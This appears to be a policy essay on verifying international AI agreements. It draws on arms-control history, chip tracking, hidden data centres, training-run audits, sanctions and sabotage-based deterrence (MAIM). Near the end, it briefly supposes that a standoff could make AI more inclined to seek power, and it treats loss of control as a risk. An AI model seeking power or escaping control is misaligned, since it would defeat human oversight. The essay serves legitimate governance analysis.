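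Iraq evaded nuclear safeguards without having to falsify much of its accounting. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb in buildings the inspectors did not visit. They enriched uranium with calutrons, machines built around giant magnets, which the Manhattan Project had used and other countries had long since abandoned as inefficient. Western intelligence agencies largely missed the calutrons.

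After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and a defector told them what to look for. That June they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out of a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it declare more of their activities, let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice, and allow them to take swabs that can pick up specks of uranium. An AI agreement that only checked declared data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

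### When does a technology allow inspection?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how easily an agreement can limit a weapon depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. The harder that is, the more closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. They applied this theory to 24 technologies. The table shows four of them, along with Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI.

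| Technology | Are military uses easy to tell apart? | Is it widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Yes | No | SALT, checked by satellite |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Naval treaties without inspections |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with close inspection |
| Biological agents since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban without inspections |
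| AI | No | Yes | They expect agreements to fail |

Cold War missile talks suggest that rivals can check each other more easily when military and civilian technology look different. In 1964 the two superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted inspectors on the ground to tell them apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

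A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have been hard to verify. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on such a ban, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. Only close inspection could have shown whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but inspection would have exposed military and commercial secrets, and the talks failed.

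The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons programme inside what looked like a civilian drug industry. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

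Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be hard to check, like biology. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and businesses and armed forces will use AI so widely that governments will not let foreigners examine it. They recommend rules about behaviour instead of possession, although governments could then respond only after the harm was done.

Vaynman and Volpe are probably right about military uses of AI, but their forecast applies less well to a limit on the size of all training runs, because inspectors checking such a limit would not need to know whether a model was for hospitals or missiles. Their cases also cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors, so they do not test an agreement about chips.

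Inspections could still expose secrets, because one data centre can serve a bank and an air force on the same day. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses this conflict between transparency and security. It also discusses the difficulty of proving that a country hasn't cheated, which no number of clean inspections can do. The report still considers verification workable in some areas, though it expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons.

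### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job of verifying an agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that have been hidden, and preventing misuse of chips that are already monitored.

Tracking new chips looks feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A country might build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could currently hide one advanced enough for frontier AI.

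Existing chips are a bigger problem. Public research can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, through 2025, smugglers brought into China chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), with a central estimate of 660,000. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses trade and company records to trace some of the smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. An agreement would have to start with a count of existing chips, and a government could leave out any it had bought through smugglers.

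Chips could also be built with a secret key that lets them answer a signal from a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives one thousandth of a second after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. This would reveal chips that had left their registered site, but not what they were being used for. It would also miss older chips without the feature and any whose key someone had extracted. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American investigators have used a cruder method, secretly putting location trackers in some suspicious shipments.

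If chips disappear, investigators can look for the building that houses them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) counts such searches among the "national technical means" that a country can use without anyone's permission, as in the Cold War. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look unusual on such a small building. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

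Whether a small hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposals usually limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27. The times in the table are based on the assumption that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

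| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A low limit is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but it is much easier to break in secret. If the limit were 10^27, inspectors could safely miss a site with 10,000 chips. If it were 10^24, they would have to find sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, which satellites cannot reliably do.

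Electricity records can help to find sites that draw 10 megawatts or more, since data centres use power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power this way, and a government could run a data centre without the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much.

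A government could also try to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100 chips could run on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat, but repairs would be very hard. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted every three hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have a problem every half-hour, and technicians can't easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule under the sea. Other countries could also watch the few shipyards able to build the capsules and the 60 or so ships that lay cables. Teague and colleagues think a cheating government would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

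Another way to hide a training run is to spread it over many places. Clark (2025) described work at Google DeepMind that cut the communication needed between distant sites about a hundredfold, and warned that this undermines policies built on watching large data centres. Training on ordinary phones and laptops is less of a worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. According to the essay, the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. A few dozen medium-sized sites, each too small to stand out in satellite images, would be a more serious problem.

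### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are computing. One method is to repeat small parts of a training run. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, records the data it used in between, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every file so that it cannot change the files later without being detected. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training, and check whether they get the same result.

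If a share f of the intervals is false and inspectors repeat n intervals, their chance of catching at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 5 percent false, 60 checks catch the developer about 95 percent of the time. With only one in a thousand false, that falls to about 6 percent. The method is therefore good at exposing a largely invented record but can easily miss a small change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers how a developer might fake the record. One difficulty is that AI chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so inspectors have to accept near matches, which leaves room for small deceptions.

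Repeating declared work reveals nothing about undeclared work on the same chips. Inspectors need something like the IAEA's bookkeeping to detect that. A site that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days has 900,000 chip-days to account for. If the declared training used 600,000, inspectors can ask how the rest were used. The developer will probably say that the chips were used to answer customers' questions, which are private. Measuring the traffic between chips can help check this claim, because ordinary training involves exchanging much more data between chips than answering questions does. But reinforcement learning, a common training method in which a model practises on problems, can look a lot like serving customers to an outside inspector, because much of the computing goes into producing answers.

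Human inspectors can count chips, install cameras and look for cables that lead somewhere unexpected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a building against its design, so that nobody can add a hidden room full of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, as a last resort, inspectors could have the power cut. These methods are quite strong where inspectors have full access, but they don't help with sites inspectors don't know about.

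Rivals could also learn what a leader is doing from insiders. Defectors were crucial in Iraq and in exposing the Soviet biological programme, and an informant can reveal a small site as easily as a large one. The draft treaty on superintelligence relies on whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies to find diverted chips and banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous channels, rewards, better lie detectors, and sting operations against researchers willing to join a secret project. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) notes a sharp rise in tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for information about financial crime.

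Fear can keep potential whistleblowers quiet, especially in a dictatorship. Kokotajlo's point about spies also applies to them, because few people will have anything to report once AI systems do most of the research.

### How large could a hidden project be?

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is *Plan A* (2026), by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, chip factories and data centres register with governments and accept inspections, and either country can eventually halt the other's chips remotely.

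*Additional research for Plan A* and the discussion below it estimate how much AI computing power China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. The 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a central estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures do not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The research team had differing intuitions about them and remains very uncertain.

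A million and a half H100-equivalents is more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI computing power smuggled into China through 2025. One reader pointed out that this much could run more than a million simulated human minds, by a common estimate of the brain's computing power. The AI Futures Project replies that the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents by then, with around half used for AI research. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project advances slowly because it has only 500,000, about 0.5% of what everyone else uses for research.

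This reply depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. In an online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a critic argued that someone will probably discover a much more efficient way to train AI, and that limits on large data centres would then achieve little. The critic said the plan's openness would make this worse, because a secret project could read about the discovery along with everyone else, and preferred to restrict the sharing of AI research. Another reader thought a breakthrough on modest hardware was unlikely, arguing that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale.

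Restricting research would create its own trust problem. Another participant observed that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept a very efficient method secret from everyone else, each government could run it without the other knowing. The critic wanted to delay such a discovery and did not claim to have a way of checking on governments once it had been made.

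### Does AI need its own IAEA?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong model because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. The IAEA can track uranium and plutonium because they are scarce, physical and have few uses, whereas software spreads easily and has many ordinary uses. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on the rules and institutions that already govern particular uses of AI.

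Supporters of an AI agency reply that large training runs are the part of AI that resembles uranium enrichment. Both need specialised equipment from a few suppliers, large sites and a lot of power. An agency could watch those runs and leave the everyday use of AI alone.

The reply is good for today's largest models, but the resemblance is likely to weaken. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold will still be about right in 50 years. The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit and finding smaller sites. It would also have to catch a forbidden training run before the run finished. Inspectors may still find and recover plutonium that a country has stolen, but the owner of a finished model can copy it in an afternoon. Horowitz and Kahn's objection therefore applies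 fully once a model is finished. An agency set up soon could be useful for some years, but it is unlikely to last as long as the IAEA has.

### Checking the leader

Under SALT and the INF Treaty, two roughly equal powers checked each other's compliance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, stronger states checked weaker ones, and the five recognised nuclear powers never had to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. If only one actor had frontier AI, weaker states would have to check the strongest actor.

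The nearest precedent is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. International inspectors watched the United States destroy its chemical weapons, which it finished doing in 2023. Although the United States had already decided it could do without these weapons, Congress still allowed the president to refuse short-notice inspections and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. An AI leader would have more reason to resist inspection, because foreigners would be examining the technology that gave it its lead.

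A leader would also cheat differently from a follower. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden data centres are the hardest part of the problem, which is true of a follower that has to break the rules on a small scale. A leader with most of the world's chips could do the forbidden work in its registered data centres and describe it as customer service or safety testing. To detect this, outsiders would need a permanent presence inside those buildings. As the United Nations paper points out, a developer's own reports do not replace outside checks.

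Counting chips might not reveal some of the most important work. A leader could promise not to use its best model to design the next one, then use the model to suggest experiments and write code on a small share of its machines. To check that promise, rivals would need to see records of what the model did inside the laboratory and interview the people who worked with it.

A leader might have reasons to let rivals check what it is doing. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They accepted inspections partly because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany had no bomb. An AI leader that wanted its rivals to tolerate its lead would be in a similar position. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports Plan A's proposal to publish the research itself, so that everyone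 can see what is dangerous and stop doing it. The leader would lose most of its lead by doing this. Unlike a photograph of a missile silo, which doesn't show how to build a missile, the records that would best prove a laboratory's restraint would also reveal much of what it knows.

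## What could a leader make others do, and who could restrain the leader?

Detecting a violation helps little unless someone can respond to it. Past leaders often won concessions by cutting other countries off from things they needed, such as telegraph cables, dollars or computer chips, though this worked best when they demanded little. Attacks on nuclear programmes sometimes delayed them but rarely stopped them for good. Leaders held back largely because rivals could retaliate. An actor that alone had frontier AI might eventually be able to remove that threat.

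### Pressure without war

British companies owned most of the world's undersea cables, so many other countries' telegrams passed through British stations. During the Boer War, which began in 1899, British censors read telegrams to and from southern Africa and restricted the use of codes. French and German merchants complained, and their governments backed new cables that avoided British territory. Germany opened a line to New York in 1900 and a second in 1904.

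On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war, the British cable ship *Alert* cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to use radio, which anyone could intercept, or other countries' cables. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram over an American diplomatic line, offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers read the message. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war that April, though German submarine attacks probably mattered more.

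Britain had less success using its networks to cripple the German economy. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Admiralty planned to wreck German finance quickly by denying Germany British shipping, insurance and communications. In his account, the government backed away from the plan within weeks because it hurt British merchants and angered the neutral Americans. Other historians doubt that the plan was as central to British strategy as Lambert suggests.

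The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) call this kind of pressure "weaponized interdependence". Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because people want to connect where others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain used the panopticon effect when it read telegrams and the chokepoint effect when it cut cables.

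The dollar gives the United States both information about foreign payments and power over foreign banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Foreign banks need access to American banks to move dollars, so they obey American rules even outside the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

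The United States had its clearest success against an ally, Britain. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The pound came under pressure, and President Eisenhower refused to support it or let Britain draw on the IMF until Britain agreed to withdraw. British troops had left by Christmas. Britain could meet the demand without endangering itself, and it had nowhere else to borrow so much so quickly. French leaders concluded that they could not rely on the United States, which strengthened support for a French atomic bomb.

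In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied about 200 uses of economic sanctions and judged about a third at least partly successful. The success rate was about half when the sanctioning country wanted only a modest policy change. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, attributing most of the rest to force or other causes.

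Iran illustrates how the size of a demand affects whether a country complies. In 2012 Europe stopped buying Iranian oil and SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, restored its sanctions and demanded much more. Iran enriched more uranium and learned to sell oil to China through obscure traders and ageing tankers. European governments set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction because few companies would risk losing the American market.

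Substitutes for a dominant network develop slowly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia kept fighting, and by the end of 2023 buyers were paying for about a third of its exports in Chinese yuan. The dollar still made up more than half of the world's official reserves in 2024.

Chip supplies have worked in a similar way. In 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an agreement over sanctions violations. ZTE had to halt its main business within a month, and paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board to get the ban lifted. In 2020 the United States stopped foreign factories that used American technology from making chips for Huawei. Washington wanted to weaken the company, so Huawei could not end the ban by paying a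 fine. Its phone sales collapsed, but by 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a fairly advanced Chinese-made chip.

China has chokepoints too. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks China and the United States agreed to a one-year truce, in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

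An AI leader would have a hub of its own if other countries' companies and ministries ran on its models. It could learn a lot from their questions, and it could cut them off within minutes. The harm from being cut off would depend on the alternatives. In late 2026 a customer who lost access to the best American models could switch to an open-weight model about three months behind, so the threat was fairly weak. It would be much stronger if the leader were years ahead. Customers who foresaw that would want a fallback, as Germany did when it laid its own cables. A downloaded model running on chips in the customer's own country is harder to cut off than a cable in the English Channel, although the chips will eventually need replacing.

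### Attacking a rival's nuclear programme

When economic pressure fails, a leader can try to destroy what it fears. The record for nuclear programmes is mixed.

| Case | What attackers destroyed | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1961–1964 | Nothing | None | Atomic test in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967 |
| Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor, before it started up | Closed one route to a bomb; overall effect disputed | A larger secret programme, which ended after the 1991 war |
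| North Korea, 1994 | Nothing | About eight years at its plutonium site, by agreement | First atomic test in 2006 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Much of its enrichment equipment | American estimates ranged from a few months to two years | Iran restricted inspections; a second war began in February 2026 |
| Iran, 2026 | Much of its armed forces; its supreme leader was killed | Too early to judge | Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz |

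President Kennedy seriously considered trying to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage teams from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He said that a Chinese bomb would change little, that American intelligence might not know all the important sites, and that China could rebuild within a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

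*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites these deliberations as evidence that fear of a rival's breakthrough can lead governments to contemplate measures that once seemed unthinkable. But the case is also evidence that a much stronger country can consider an attack for years and then decide against it. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not strike them either.

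The usual example of success is Israel's attack on Osirak in June 1981, when eight F-16s wrecked the French-built reactor. Defenders of the attack say that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack turned an unfocused effort into a determined secret one. The calutrons that inspectors found in 1991 fit her argument, since they belonged to the programme Iraq built after the attack. A secret revival is not inevitable, though, since Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

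North Korea could deter an attack without a nuclear bomb. In 1994 the Pentagon drew up plans to destroy the reactor at Yongbyon. But Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders estimated that a war would cause more than 500,000 American and South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The freeze still delayed North Korea's plutonium programme for longer than American officials expected the 2025 bombing of Iran to delay its nuclear programme.

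Around 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Iran replaced them within months. In June 2025 Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists and bombed nuclear sites, and American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, which lay under a mountain. Afterwards the IAEA could not verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it, enough for roughly ten nuclear bombs if enriched further.

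The 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed how limited an overwhelming military advantage can be. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the United States used AI to help choose targets and struck more than 2,000 in four days. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines. In early June, Ferguson wrote that the American government had tacitly admitted it could not reopen the strait by force without unacceptable losses.

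Data centres are easier to hit than a plant under a mountain, but a strike on one may achieve less. The developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere, much as Iran could move its uranium before the bombing. The world also has more than 20 million frontier AI chips, so a site with 100,000 of them holds about half a percent of the total. An attacker would probably have to hit many sites, or the factories in Taiwan that make the chips, to set the American programme back by a year. The same attack would delay a follower such as China for longer than the leader, because China would find it harder to replace its losses.

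### Mutual assured destruction

No one has attacked the territory of a nuclear superpower to stop it from building a weapon. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two countries can each absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. This depends on how many weapons would survive the attack. In the 1960s the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted enough surviving weapons to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Both countries put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find.

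This made missile defences look dangerous. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900. The remaining 100 would still be a terrible threat. But if the attacker had missile defences that could stop 95 of them, only five would get through, and the attacker might take the risk. The weaker country would then want to build more missiles, or to launch early in a crisis before it lost them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which kept missile defences so small that each country stayed vulnerable. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

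MAD did not prevent wars in Korea, Vietnam or Afghanistan, and it could have failed to prevent a nuclear war. In 1983 Soviet satellites appeared to detect five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. A threat to destroy cities is also poorly suited to lesser disputes. Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threatening all-out nuclear war over them was so dangerous that nobody would believe the threat.

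### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the company Scale AI, believe that something similar already restrains an AI leader. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would expect to be at its mercy if it succeeded, and in danger along with everyone else if it lost control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a state that foresaw this would not start one.

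Hendrycks and colleagues describe how attacks on an AI developer could escalate. Spies first read the developer's messages. Hackers or insiders then quietly spoil its training runs, which often go wrong anyway, so the developer may not suspect sabotage. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a large data centre to protect it could make it take three to five times as long to build and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers could still get in.

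*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes ways to reduce the danger of a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Governments would agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They would also promise not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. The paper treats the standoff as temporary, lasting until better verification allows states to develop AI together more safely.

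Under MAIM, a country acts first to stop something from being built, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They use this difference to answer the objection that victims might not know who sabotaged them, since a project can fail without anyone identifying the culprit. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States does, so attacking its data centres would be more like attacking a far stronger North Korea.

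### Would the threat work?

The proposal works only if rivals see the attempt in time, can stop it, and keep the conflict limited. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that there has to be a level of AI progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt before smarter-than-human AI exists. Hendrycks and colleagues propose acting when AI systems begin doing AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier limit.

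The red line for sabotaging a rival's AI project is also blurry. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. But a developer can hand research over to AI gradually, so there is no particular day on which a rival has to decide whether to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no one has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because a country at peace with the United States has little to gain from such an attack. A country that expected to dominate the world would have much more reason to test the limit.

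*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, and notes that governments can get better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects. But better visibility conflicts with better security. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, and security strong enough to stop every thief would also stop foreign spies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not push for the highest level of security at AI companies.

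Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation raise what may be the most serious problem. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it might as well try for dominance. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and the loss of its data centres at 10. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 91 percent. Under mutual assured destruction, the attacker could lose its cities, so even a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

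Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could delay such a state, but making it means giving up much of the claim that MAIM could deter one. The threat would be a strong deterrent again only if sabotage might lead to a wider war, which they hope to avoid.

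Delaney puts numbers on the argument, estimating about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is fairly likely. They also imply a substantial chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

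China might instead target Taiwan. Ferguson thinks its most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the chipmaker TSMC, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. This would stop the leader from replacing its chips and wouldn't require an attack on American soil, but it could start a war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence fails if an important official hasn't "got the word" that a project could provoke an attack. A long standoff could also lead each country to build AI that strongly favours its own side and polices rivals, which might make the AI more inclined to seek power. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point in reply to their critics: if superintelligence is as decisive as people say, rivals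 will be tempted to attack whether or not anyone has a theory of deterrence.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a US race to superintelligence would be self-defeating if the assumptions used to justify it are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

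The paper describes three barriers to the United States winning a race to build the most advanced AI. First, China and Russia would see the American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Tight security would keep them from stealing the research and keeping up, but it would also give them more reason to use force. Second, a sudden leap in AI ability large enough to overwhelm every army would also be the hardest kind to control. Third, if the AI's makers did control it, the few people in charge would have as much power over other Americans as over foreigners, and could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

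Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Verification therefore need not be perfect, and they think the danger of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement.

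How much trust is required depends on the payoffs. In the first row of the table, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other government is at least 11 percent likely to do the same. The other rows change some of these numbers.

| Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Trust needed |
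|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | −100 | 1 | 93% |
| 10 | 2 | −100 | −90 | 56% |

The third row is a problem for the argument. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival and see being at an adversary's mercy as the worst outcome. The payoff for holding back alone should therefore be terrible, so a government would need to be very sure that its rival would hold back too. They can answer that a race between two countries is nearly as terrible, as in the last row, but a government still needs better than even odds that its rival will hold back. A leader who expected to win safely might also value victory above 10, and would then race whatever the other side did.

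The Manhattan Trap makes a strong case against racing carelessly, but it is weak support for doing without enforcement. The Soviet Union broke its promise not to make biological weapons, even though a biological arms race was dangerous for it too.

The AI Futures Project's scenario relies less on goodwill. Countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can disable the computing power that the other needs. Halting chips remotely would kill nobody, so threatening to do it is more believable than threatening a missile strike. It would also damage the economy, much of which would run on those chips by then. The regime's main weakness is that it works only on chips that the other side can reach, and a secret project would make sure to use others.

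### What if AI could defeat retaliation?

All of these schemes depend on nuclear deterrence. China could sabotage an American data centre and hope to survive because the United States would hesitate to make war on a nuclear power. If an AI leader could disarm China, it could also punish China for sabotage, so mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would fail as a deterrent at the same time as mutual assured destruction (MAD).

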